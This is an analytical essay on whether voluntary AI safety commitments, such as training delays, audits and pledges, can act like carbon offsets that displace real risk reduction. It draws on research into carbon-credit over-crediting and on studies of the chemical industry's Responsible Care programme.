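# Can AI safety commitments act as offsets that replace real risk reduction?

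## What it would mean for a safety commitment to work as an offset

A safety commitment is a public promise or paid-for measure that a company or person presents as reducing the risk from AI. AI companies have promised to fund safety research, admit outside auditors, follow published policies on dangerous capabilities and pause training. Some people donate to safety organisations. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers intend).

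The value of that delay depends on how much it really reduces risk compared with what Anthropic would have done had it promised nothing. It also depends on what the delay displaced. If the delay makes Anthropic more willing to train a more dangerous model afterwards, or makes legislators less inclined to require a longer wait, some of the benefit is lost.

Buyers and critics of carbon offsets have argued over the same two questions for more than two decades, and researchers have found that most of the credits they examined overstated the reduction in emissions. AI commitments may have the same fault, but this is a hypothesis, and it could be true of an audit but not of a donation.

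### How an offset works

An offset is a reduction in harm that someone obtains elsewhere and counts against harm they go on causing. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research, gives a simple example. Germany has to cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. It pays for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that should save 10 million tonnes, so it has to cut only 90 million at home.

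The transaction has four parts. The claim is that the plant saves 10 million tonnes, and the baseline is the estimate of what would have happened without the payment. The unit is a tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. The use is that Germany subtracts the 10 million tonnes from its own obligation.

The baseline is the weakest part because nobody can observe it. If Cambodia would have built the plant anyway, the offset saves nothing, but Germany still cuts 10 million tonnes less, so the world emits 10 million tonnes more than it would have without the scheme. If the plant performs exactly as promised, world emissions are the same as they would have been without the scheme. An offset that the buyer uses in full can therefore at best break even on emissions, perhaps at a lower cost.

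AI commitments usually have a claim and an implied baseline, but they rarely have a proper unit and almost never have an explicit use. A carbon buyer uses a credit by "retiring" it, which means permanently removing it from an electronic registry to claim the reduction. AI has no such registry, and Amodei did not say that Anthropic would count its six weeks against anything.

On its face, the delay looks more like what the Offset Guide, a reference work on carbon credits, calls a mitigation contribution, in which the buyer pays for a reduction without claiming to have compensated for its own emissions. Alshamsi, in the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), recommends this kind of claim for nature projects because the buyer stays responsible for its own cuts. Most AI safety commitments read like contributions, but they could still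 work as offsets in practice if companies, governments or the public behave as though the commitments had compensated for the risks a company creates.

### How a reduction can fall short

Six terms from the carbon literature cover most of what goes wrong. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

- Additionality is the property of a reduction that would not have happened without the commitment or payment. Under a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. If it had, the delay was not additional.

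- Over-crediting means claiming or awarding more reduction than anyone achieved. Anyone who reads the six weeks as a six-week postponement of dangerous AI over-credits them, if Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is roughly right that the postponement is two or three days.

- Leakage is harm that moves elsewhere, or arises elsewhere, when someone reduces it in one place. A developer pauses, its customers and researchers leave for a rival, and the rival speeds up.

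- Permanence concerns whether a reduction lasts or whether someone can later undo it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, documents how an Anthropic promise to pause became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

- Double counting is counting one reduction towards more than one promise or target. Anthropic has pledged to host outside evaluators with employee-like access, and according to Amodei a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. If Anthropic and the government each report the same evaluators as a separate gain, they count them twice.

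- Adverse selection is the tendency of those who would have complied anyway to be the ones who join. Fifteen companies made the voluntary commitments that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines. If the companies that already tested their models were the readiest to sign, the list of signatures overstates what the commitments changed.

A pause in AI development causes leakage only if it makes competitors go faster than they otherwise would have. People often use the word for a different problem, that a lone pause achieves little. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that a pause, which Anthropic has floated, would need the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. A Fudan University commentary on a pause mechanism explains that a laboratory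 that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. This doesn't establish leakage, which would take separate evidence that the pause made competitors speed up.

### The arithmetic

Let *C* be the reduction in risk that a commitment claims to deliver. Two ratios then describe what happens to it.

The achievement ratio, *a*, is the reduction achieved divided by the reduction claimed. It adapts the "offset achievement ratio" from *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024). A project with a ratio of 50% achieved half the reductions it received credits for.

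The substitution share, *s*, is the extra risk someone takes, or the risk reduction they forgo, because of the commitment, again as a fraction of the reduction claimed.

The commitment lowers risk by *aC* and the displacement raises it by *sC*. Compared with a world in which nobody made the commitment, the net change in risk is therefore

(*s* − *a*)*C*

and a negative result means that risk has fallen. Take *C* = 100 and *a* = 0.16, a round figure close to what Probst and colleagues estimated for the carbon credits they studied.

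| Substitution share (*s*) | Reduction achieved | Risk added or reduction forgone | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| 0.16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | +84 |

Suppose a commitment promises to cut risk by 100 units but delivers only 16. If it displaces no other risk reduction, risk still falls by 16. If it displaces 10 units of other risk reduction, a tenth of what it promised, risk falls by only 6. If everyone assumes the promise was kept in full and reduces other safety efforts by the same 100 units, risk rises by 84.

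A weak commitment therefore still helps if it achieves more risk reduction than it displaces. A critic who proves that a company delivered a sixth of what it promised has shown that the company exaggerated, but not that the promise did any harm. A commitment that delivers 90% of the risk reduction it claims, but displaces other reductions equal to the full claim, raises risk by 10% of the claimed amount. On this accounting, it is worse than one that delivers a sixth of its claim and displaces a tenth.

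Displacement is measured against the risk reduction a pledge claims, rather than the reduction it achieves, because people relax in response to the safety they believe they have. A minister who thinks a pledge has removed 100 units of risk will set policy for a world with 100 fewer units, however many the pledge actually removed. In the formula, exaggeration therefore does harm only when people act on it.

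Most of the failings in the list above lower *a*. A reduction that would have happened anyway adds nothing to it, leakage subtracts from it, and a promise stops contributing once the company withdraws it. Adverse selection is a common reason why the baseline was wrong. Double counting matters when someone adds up several commitments, because it raises the total claimed without raising the total achieved. A rival that speeds up after a pause could in principle count under either ratio. The simplest rule is to treat the speed-up as leakage, inside *a*, and to keep *s* for risks that people take, or protections they give up, because they think the commitment has covered them.

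Displacement can come from the company or from government. A developer that trusts a new safeguard may release a more capable model than it otherwise would, which uses up some of the safety gain. The Center for Global Development's *Ranking Carbon Offsets* describes a concern that governments will delay new emissions rules because the rules would end their own industries' offset income. Once the law requires a cut, the cut is no longer additional and earns no credit. AI companies earn no such income from their pledges, so their pledges do not create this incentive. The more likely route in AI is that a legislature drops a bill requiring testing because companies have already pledged to test voluntarily. That bill might have reduced risk by several times what the pledge claimed, so *s* can be larger than 1.

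This is an accounting identity, true by definition, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular commitment displaced anything. For most AI commitments nobody has measured either *a* or *s*, and the 0.16 in the table comes from carbon projects involving forests, stoves and wind farms. Even for carbon, there is better evidence for one ratio than for the other. Probst and colleagues estimated achievement from 14 studies of crediting projects, but they describe the effect of credits on buyers' other climate efforts as a matter of considerable debate. Romm and colleagues are more definite, writing that bad credits replace real reductions.

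### AI risk has no tonne

The comparison between safety commitments and carbon offsets is weakest on the unit of measurement. One carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and an agreed conversion, global-warming potential, puts methane and other gases in the same unit. A tonne avoided in Cambodia can cancel a tonne emitted in Germany because both have the same effect on the climate.

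Nothing similar exists for AI. The dangers that Amodei lists include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model, and there is no accepted way to calculate how much extra risk from one of these a better defence against another would offset. It is also unclear how to add up risks of a single catastrophe, where harm does not build up gradually as it does with carbon emissions. In practice, people use proxies such as dollars donated, computing power set aside, promises kept or days of delay.

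Days are probably the best developed of these. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to study a rule under which a company must wait before using a new AI model in its own AI research. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They rightly set aside whether the time gained would be enough to reduce the risk, because a month's delay is the same length whether people spend it on urgent security work or do nothing.

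A stand-in for risk can still settle some cases. The sign of (*s* − *a*)*C* depends only on whether displacement exceeds achievement, so both need only be measured in the same unit. Suppose legislators were about to impose the 60-day wait, but a voluntary 14-day wait persuaded them to impose nothing. On Gould and Bostock's figures, the voluntary wait gains 37 days and displaces 126, a net loss of 89 days. If the claim is 37 days and is delivered in full, *a* is 1 and *s* is about 3.4. The example is invented and assumes that both waits would bind the same companies. It also assumes that a day of delay is worth about the same under either wait, but it doesn't require knowing how much risk a day removes.

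This method does not work when the achievement is a research grant and the displaced measure is a licensing law. Someone then has to judge which would have mattered more, and reasonable people will differ, sometimes enough to disagree about whether the net effect is positive or negative.

### Safety-washing

Critics of AI companies more often accuse them of safety-washing, which means presenting a product or company as safer than it is. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Safety-washing is harder to prove because people who work on AI disagree about which steps make a system safe, whereas an outsider can at least try to measure a factory's emissions.

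Safety-washing overlaps with over-crediting, but it doesn't require displacement. A company can publish a flattering safety page that nobody acts on. Readers are misled, but *a* is close to zero, *s* is zero, and the risk doesn't change. An offset can also do harm without dishonesty. For example, a company may accurately report an audit that lowers risk a little, and a regulator who overrates audits may then cancel an inspection that would have lowered it more.

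Research on corporate safety language mostly bears on the first of these problems. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three companies that make AI chatbots. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. They also argue that this language presents the companies as proactive stewards and limits outside oversight. The claim about oversight is a claim about displacement. A close reading of company documents can make it plausible, but establishing it would require evidence of a decision that went differently because of the language, such as a regulator dropping an inspection or a company releasing a model it would otherwise have held back.

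## Carbon credits: how over-crediting was measured

Carbon credits are the clearest case outside AI in which researchers have measured how far promised reductions fall short. Registries have issued credits for about 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each credit belongs to a project with a location, a start date and a published calculation, all of which outsiders can check.

### How a developer earns a credit

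A project developer might protect a forest, build a wind farm or hand out efficient stoves. The developer picks one of the calculation methods that a crediting programme has approved. The largest programme was the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol created. The two biggest private certifiers are Verra and the Gold Standard.

The developer then forecasts the baseline. Once the project is running, the developer subtracts the project's actual emissions from that forecast. An outside auditor checks the result, and a registry issues one credit for each tonne of difference.

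The number of credits a forest project earns depends heavily on its forecast of deforestation, called the baseline. The developer chooses a "reference area", measures how quickly it lost trees in the past and projects that loss forward. Baselines have tended to stay fixed for ten years, and West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* that a lot can change in that time. Brazil's government cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012. Projects in the Brazilian Amazon that based their forecasts on the years before 2004 probably looked more effective than they were, because they got credit for what the government had done.

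### How researchers check it

To test a credit, researchers replace the forecast with something they can observe. They have four main ways of doing this.

- In a randomised trial, they give an efficient stove to some households and not to others, then compare how much wood each group burns.
- In matching, they pair each patch of project forest with an unprotected patch that has a similar slope, elevation, travel time to the nearest town and history of clearing.
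- In a synthetic control, they blend several unprotected areas, weighting them so that the blend lost trees at the same rate as the project area did before the project began. What happens to the blend afterwards is their estimate of what would have happened to the project area.
- For a chemical plant, they can use the plant's own records from periods when it could not earn credits.

Probst and colleagues calculate the achievement ratio with a short formula, in which *C* is the number of credits issued:

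*a* = (*A* × *I*) / *C*, where *I* = *B* − (*P* + *L*)

*B* is what would have been emitted without the project, *P* is what the project emitted, *L* is leakage, and *A* is a number between 0 and 1 for additionality. Suppose a project receives 100 credits but, judging by the control group, emissions would have been 80 tonnes without it. The project emits 40 tonnes and shifts another 10 tonnes elsewhere, so *I* is 30. If the project is fully additional, the ratio is 30%. If it would have gone ahead anyway, *A* and the ratio are both 0.

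### The overall result

Probst and colleagues started with 64,993 search results and kept 65 studies that had a credible comparison. Of these, 14 evaluated 2,346 projects that sold credits. The other 51 looked at similar work that earned no credits, and the team used them only as background. The projects and methods the team could assess account for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. About 812 million of the 972 million probably do not represent real emissions reductions, which leaves roughly 16% that do.

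| Project type | Achievement ratio | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | One study, 1,494 subsidised wind farms |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Two studies, 106 projects |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Two studies, 52 projects |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Waste-gas records from two projects in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies, 48 projects |
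| Destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants | 68% | Waste-gas records from a handful of plants |

These figures are less exact than they look. Where studies found no statistically significant reduction, Probst and colleagues entered the ratio as zero, though those studies could have missed a small real effect. For stoves and avoided deforestation, the team applied the average from the studied projects to every credit issued under the same methods.

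The estimate also leaves out permanence and double counting, which probably makes it too generous. One study the team cites found that forest developers received 26.5% more credits than they should have, given the risk that fire or logging would later undo their work. More than half of cookstove projects operate in areas where someone else is selling credits for protecting the forest, so two developers may be claiming credit for protecting the same trees.

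The review is also not fully independent of the evidence it reviews, because at least five of the underlying studies share authors with it. Even so, it scores well on a standard checklist for systematic reviews. Fernández Salguero (2025) rates its quality as high in *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, a review of reviews. He also gives a high certainty rating to the finding that the vast majority of voluntary credits do not represent real, additional reductions. The 16% is best read as an estimate for these six project types, because Probst and colleagues found no eligible studies of some other types, such as landfill gas and carbon capture.

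### Forests that their owners were already sparing

Most credits for US forest management come from a programme run by the California Air Resources Board, a state regulator. The programme usually sets a project's baseline at the average carbon per hectare for forests of the same type in the same region.

Suppose the regional average is 100 tonnes per hectare and an owner who seldom logs has 130. The owner can enrol, change nothing and collect credits for the extra 30 tonnes. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (Coffield and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most of these projects, the first batch of credits goes mainly to carbon that was already above the baseline at the start.

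Stapp and colleagues, whose study is in the review, compared 90 projects with similar land outside the programme. Owners of the enrolled land had been logging it less than the regional average for decades before they joined. Over the first five years, enrolment made no detectable difference to logging overall, because investment funds that owned timberland cut back while other owners logged more. Coffield and colleagues reached the same result for 16 projects in California.

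This over-crediting is a measured example of adverse selection, which can happen without anyone lying. A regional average is a fair forecast for a forest chosen at random, but owners choose whether to enrol, and the offer is worth most to those who had no plans to log.

The choice of region can make over-crediting worse. In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) estimated average over-crediting of nearly 30% and traced it to projects on land whose mix of tree species differs from that of the region used for the average. That is much milder than a ratio of zero because the study corrected only one error in the baseline, the regional average, and did not test whether the owner did anything differently.

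### Wind farms that needed no subsidy

The Clean Development Mechanism tested additionality directly. A developer calculated the expected return on a wind farm with and without income from credits. If the return reached a benchmark only with the credits, the project counted as additional. The Indian environment ministry, an accredited evaluator and a UN board each reviewed the application. But the developer supplied the numbers, often without the underlying data, and officials could not verify them.

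Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, avoided this problem with a method that doesn't require knowing a wind farm's finances. They identified 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits, and looked for pairs of farms, one with credits and one without, in the same state and year. If the farm with credits was larger, windier and closer to the grid than the one built without them, it must have been the better investment. Since the worse investment went ahead without credits, the better one would very likely have done so too.

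One pair comes from Gujarat in 2011. The subsidised farm at Jangi had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed an unsubsidised farm of 7.5 megawatts. The Surajbari farm was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt installed, and its substation was three miles farther away.

Calel and colleagues found such a match for 257 of the 476 registered farms, and these 257 received 52% of the approved credits. These figures are minimums, because a farm without a match may also have been viable on its own. If polluters in rich countries used all of the matched farms' credits, world emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. To make up for that, the remaining farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received, which seems unlikely.

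The method's weak point is that a wind farm's profitability depends on more than size, wind and distance. For example, a difficult landowner could make an otherwise good site a bad investment. The team tested for this by comparing farms within the same village, with the same turbine maker and with the same type of developer, and the result held.

The scheme did worse than a lottery would have. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, who wanted projects that contributed most to development and so backed large wind farms in good locations, which least needed help. The UN board had too few resources and too little political freedom to reject many of them. Income from credits was also small compared with income from selling electricity, so it rarely determined whether anyone built a wind farm.

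Selection had a larger effect in Chinese manufacturing. Chen, Ryan and Xu report in *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025) that firms which registered projects with the same UN scheme had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years. Emissions rose by 25% at firms whose applications failed. Using a model of firms' investment decisions, they attribute 70% of the rise at registered firms to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval. They attribute the other 30% to firms using their more efficient equipment to produce more.

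### Stoves that did not replace the old ones

An efficient stove burns less wood per meal, so a developer can claim credits for the wood a household no longer burns. The calculation multiplies several estimates, including how many households use the stove, how much wood it saves and what share of that wood would not have grown back. Small overestimates in each therefore compound into a large one.

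In one project in India that the UN scheme had approved, Aung and colleagues randomly gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households. The households with new stoves burned about as much wood as the others. About 40% of them had kept using the old stove, and the researchers suspected that some were also cooking larger meals. Unlike the wind farms, the stoves may well have been additional, since the households got them only because of the project, but they did not save wood.

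In a second, much broader study in the review, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 projects, replacing the developers' assumptions with values from published research. They estimated that the actual reduction was 10.9% of the claimed amount. Many developers had relied on laboratory efficiency ratings or on occasional surveys, in which people tend to give the answer they think the visitor wants. However, some projects used emission factors that were too low, which reduced the credits they earned.

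### What the better projects did differently

One Gold Standard method for stove credits meters stove or fuel use directly. Probst and colleagues report that it has the lowest risk of over-crediting of all the stove methods researchers have examined. A meter replaces the most doubtful estimates with a measurement, but it can't measure what the household would have burned without the new stove.

HFC-23 projects did best because paying a factory to destroy this gas nearly always changes what the factory does. It has no commercial reason to destroy the gas unless someone pays it or the law requires it. The gas is also much easier to measure than a forest.

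But credits for destroying HFC-23 were worth much more than the refrigerant, so some factories ran overtime to make more waste gas. Two plants in the UN scheme produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits. At two SF6 projects in Russia, waste gas rose to as much as 85 times the standard default value once the operators could profit from it, which is why SF6 scores 16% and HFC-23 scores 68%. So a project that is fully additional and accurately metered can still earn too many credits if the developer can push up the baseline.

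### Two teams, the same forests

Researchers agree much less about avoided deforestation than about wind farms. West and colleagues used synthetic controls and found that projects had significantly reduced deforestation at only six of 26 sites. Developers had expected 89 million credits by 2020 from the projects with enough data, but the team judged that only 5.5 million of these, or 6%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

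A reply, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), objects that most of the control areas failed common tests of suitability, and that 24 projects not chosen at random cannot represent the whole market. It also identifies two calculation errors and estimates that correcting them would raise the share of real credits by 62%. If that is a relative increase, the share would rise from 6% to about 10%. The objection about control areas is more serious, because a poor control group can bias the estimate in either direction by an unknown amount.

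A second team, led by Guizar-Coutiño, matched small patches of forest instead of whole project areas. For the 26 projects that both teams studied, West's estimates average 10.5% and Guizar-Coutiño's average 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects are only moderately correlated, at 0.4. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that these projects as a group delivered far less than they claimed, but it isn't strong enough to grade a single project with much confidence.

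Later work has narrowed the argument. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos' *REDD Results and Realities*, they could match only 13.2% of the credits to forest that a project had preserved.

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West and Guizar-Coutiño, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 projects had slowed deforestation, although the effect was statistically significant for only 12. In total, the developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support, so the projects together achieved about 9% of what was claimed. The typical project achieved about a quarter of its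 claim. The nine largest issuers of credits account for much of the difference, and without them the combined figure is also about a quarter. Julia Jones, a co-author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that bad credits "do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

Swinfield and colleagues also identified why the baselines were wrong, using 17 projects with enough data. On average, reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the land they were supposed to represent. For one project in Peru, the average journey to the nearest healthcare (a stand-in for remoteness) took 14 hours from the reference area and 26 hours from the project. Loggers and farmers clear accessible forest first, so the baseline was too high.

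The choice of reference area explains about 57% of the excess and the developers' forecasting models about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because differences in how satellites detect clearing reduced the excess. The split is rough because it is based on only 17 projects.

Defenders of the credits also argue that outsiders miss local threats to a forest that only the developer knows about. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They compared 23 projects' claims with their own new estimates and found that developers had overstated avoided deforestation by a factor of 3.9, although five projects had claimed too little. If an unknown factor influenced both the location of projects and the rate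 of clearing as strongly as accessibility, the strongest measured factor, 13 of the 23 projects would still have claimed too much. If the unknown factor were three times as strong as accessibility, six would still have claimed too much.

Hidden threats could therefore explain a few cases but probably not the overall pattern. Most estimates of avoided deforestation are now between about a tenth and a quarter of what developers claimed, and the remaining dispute is mostly about where in that range the true figure is.

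### Can better rules fix it?

Romm and colleagues conclude that many of the most popular project types have intractable quality problems. Their best evidence is that reform has failed more than once. The Clean Development Mechanism had stricter oversight than any other programme of its time, yet a 2016 analysis for the European Commission found that 85% of the projects it covered were unlikely to deliver additional, correctly measured reductions. California designed its programme to avoid those failings, but researchers found large-scale over-crediting there too.

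They say over-crediting happens because hardly anyone in the market gains from accuracy. Every credit counts as one tonne, so buyers prefer cheap ones. Registries earn a fee for each credit they issue, and developers hire and pay the auditors. Officials also cannot see a developer's private reasons for going ahead with a project, so even perfect monitoring of emissions would not stop adverse selection.

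Fernández Salguero gives this review a low score for method, partly because it had no preregistered protocol and no second person checked which studies to include. These omissions are a reason for caution about its coverage of the literature, but they do not weaken the argument about incentives much.

Reformers want to keep the credits but tighten selection. Probst and colleagues suggest accepting only project types that are very likely to be additional, and preventing developers from choosing favourable data. Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after researchers have compared the project with a control group. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, reports that Tang and colleagues also want to fix forest credits rather than abandon them.

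The two sides disagree less than the word "intractable" suggests. Romm and colleagues make exceptions for some clean cookstoves, landfill gas and durable removal of carbon dioxide from the air. They also want funding for forests to continue, but as mitigation contributions rather than offsets.

They disagree about whether better baselines would stay accurate despite the incentives to over-credit. Some evidence supports the reformers. For several forest projects, Swinfield and colleagues found that another approved method would have given a credible number. Developers' freedom to choose a method therefore caused some of the over-crediting, and a stricter rule could remove that freedom. Verra's newer rules have independent data providers set the baselines.

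Selection looks harder to fix. A regional government can still join a crediting programme when it expects deforestation to fall anyway. When Verra and the Gold Standard stopped accepting most new wind projects, a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, accepted them. Credits that represent real reductions would also be scarcer and more expensive, and buyers have so far shown little interest in paying for quality.

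### When an additional credit raises emissions

The studies so far look at one project at a time. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models how the rest of the economy responds when a government pays for credits from renewable energy. The payment draws capital into renewables and changes the prices of energy and other goods, so total emissions can rise or fall.

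How easily renewables can replace fossil fuel matters a great deal. The model includes the relation

*R̂* − *F̂* = σ(*P̂*_F − *P̂*_R)

where *R̂* and *F̂* are the percentage changes in renewable and fossil energy, *P̂*_F and *P̂*_R are the changes in their prices, and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. If σ is large, a fall in the price of renewables pushes fossil fuel out. If σ is zero, the right-hand side vanishes and the two must grow together, as they might if every wind farm needed a gas plant for calm days. The payment then increases the use of fossil fuel, even though every wind farm it financed was additional.

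Globus-Harris and Karney find that emissions fall by less than the credited amount for a wide range of plausible values for the US economy. In some cases, emissions rise. The achievement ratio *a* is then negative, and the project does harm even if nobody uses its credits to justify further pollution.

The error can also go the other way. Standard accounting gives no credit to a wind farm that would have existed without any payment. But if the price of credits rises, its owner has a reason to cut maintenance downtime and generate more power, and nobody counts the real reduction in emissions that results. Both effects come from a model, and their size in practice is unknown. They show that a control group of similar projects can miss changes that spread through prices, because those changes affect the control group too.

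### What AI governance lacks

The carbon researchers had a common unit, enough projects for chance differences to average out, and forests, households and firms outside the schemes to use as controls.

AI governance has no such unit and few cases. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024, while the carbon review covered 2,346 projects. The lack of a control group is probably the hardest problem. Companies that sign a commitment differ from those that do not in size, public exposure and the models they build. One developer's policy can also change what its rivals do, so the rivals' behavior does not show what would have happened without the policy.

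Some of the carbon methods need less data than this. The HFC-23 estimate rests on a handful of plants, and researchers compared some of them with the same plants' records from periods without credits. Similarly, someone could count how many models a company tested for dangerous capabilities before and after it promised to do so. This comparison could have the same problem as the Brazilian forest projects. Safety testing may have been growing across the industry anyway, and the comparison would credit all of that growth to the promise.

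The wind farm method may work better for AI safety commitments, because it needs neither a unit of risk nor a large sample. A researcher would look for a company that had less money and faced less public pressure, and that ran the same tests in the same year without promising to. If such a company exists, the one that promised would probably have run them without the promise. Like the 52% in India, the resulting count of promises that changed nothing would be a minimum, because failing to find such a company would not show that a promise had worked.

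## The chemical industry and corporate carbon buyers: do commitments displace real reductions?

Researchers who measure over-crediting study the projects that generate carbon credits. They can estimate how much forest a credit saved, but not whether the airline that bought it then put off replacing its old aircraft. Economists have looked for this kind of displacement in a voluntary programme in the US chemical industry and in the emissions records of companies that buy carbon credits.

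### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, and made it a condition of membership.

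The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Each company set its own goals and graded its own progress. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

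AI developers also write most of their own safety policies, so Responsible Care resembles an AI safety commitment more closely than a carbon credit does.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox compared members with other US chemical companies, using the toxic release reports that plants must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

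Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by only about 2. Both groups were getting cleaner, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production.

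In a stricter test that compared each company with its own record, members' shortfall in reducing total emissions remained statistically significant. But when King and Lenox measured each company against its sector since 1990, the shortfall was no longer significant, partly because this version of the test relies only on the few companies that joined or left the programme. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' reductions.

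Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals more directly with the problem that members chose to join. The programme would look worse than it is if companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, and better than it is if they joined because they were about to cut pollution anyway.

Their solution relies on whole companies joining the programme, while the pollution comes from individual plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme should remove most of the distortion, as long as Dow's actions in New Jersey do not also change how it runs the Louisiana plant.

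An early draft of the study covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' air pollution per employee was about 20% higher than nonmembers'. After the correction, the gap shrank to 3% to 5%, and the data were compatible with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore came from dirtier companies joining.

The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and reaches a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling overall by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The difference between the versions suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the model, but membership did not reduce pollution on average in either version.

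The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, estimating that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction, although a different method gave only 0.66. So the programme may have helped prevent the kind of disaster that prompted it, while doing nothing for routine pollution or making it worse.

Responsible Care never claimed a specific reduction, so nobody can calculate *a* and *s* for it separately. Comparing members with non-members gives only an estimate of the net change, (*s* − *a*)*C*. A result near zero could mean that joining changed nothing, or that members made real improvements and relaxed their efforts elsewhere by the same amount. If the 15.9% estimate is right, displacement was larger than achievement.

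The comparison could also understate the programme's benefits. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined, and so made them improve faster. Some of the non-members' progress would then be due to the programme. The comparison would also miss any harm the programme did by discouraging Congress from passing a stricter law, because members and non-members would both have polluted more.

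### How joining could make a company dirtier

Free riding, in which a company signs, benefits from the reputation and changes nothing, can explain why members did no better than non-members. It can explain why members might do worse only if joining also removed some pressure that would otherwise have made them improve.

King and Lenox describe two ways a shared industry code could protect a company from blame. Without a code, companies respond to public anger differently, and campaigners can learn from those responses which companies are careless. A shared code hides these differences behind a "smoke screen". Membership also works as insurance, because after an accident a company can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

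Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft offers some support for this account. Membership had its worst effect on pollution at plants that had been relatively clean, while the dirtiest plants may have made some cuts. One would expect this pattern if the programme gave laggards useful advice and gave everyone else a reason to relax, although other explanations also fit.

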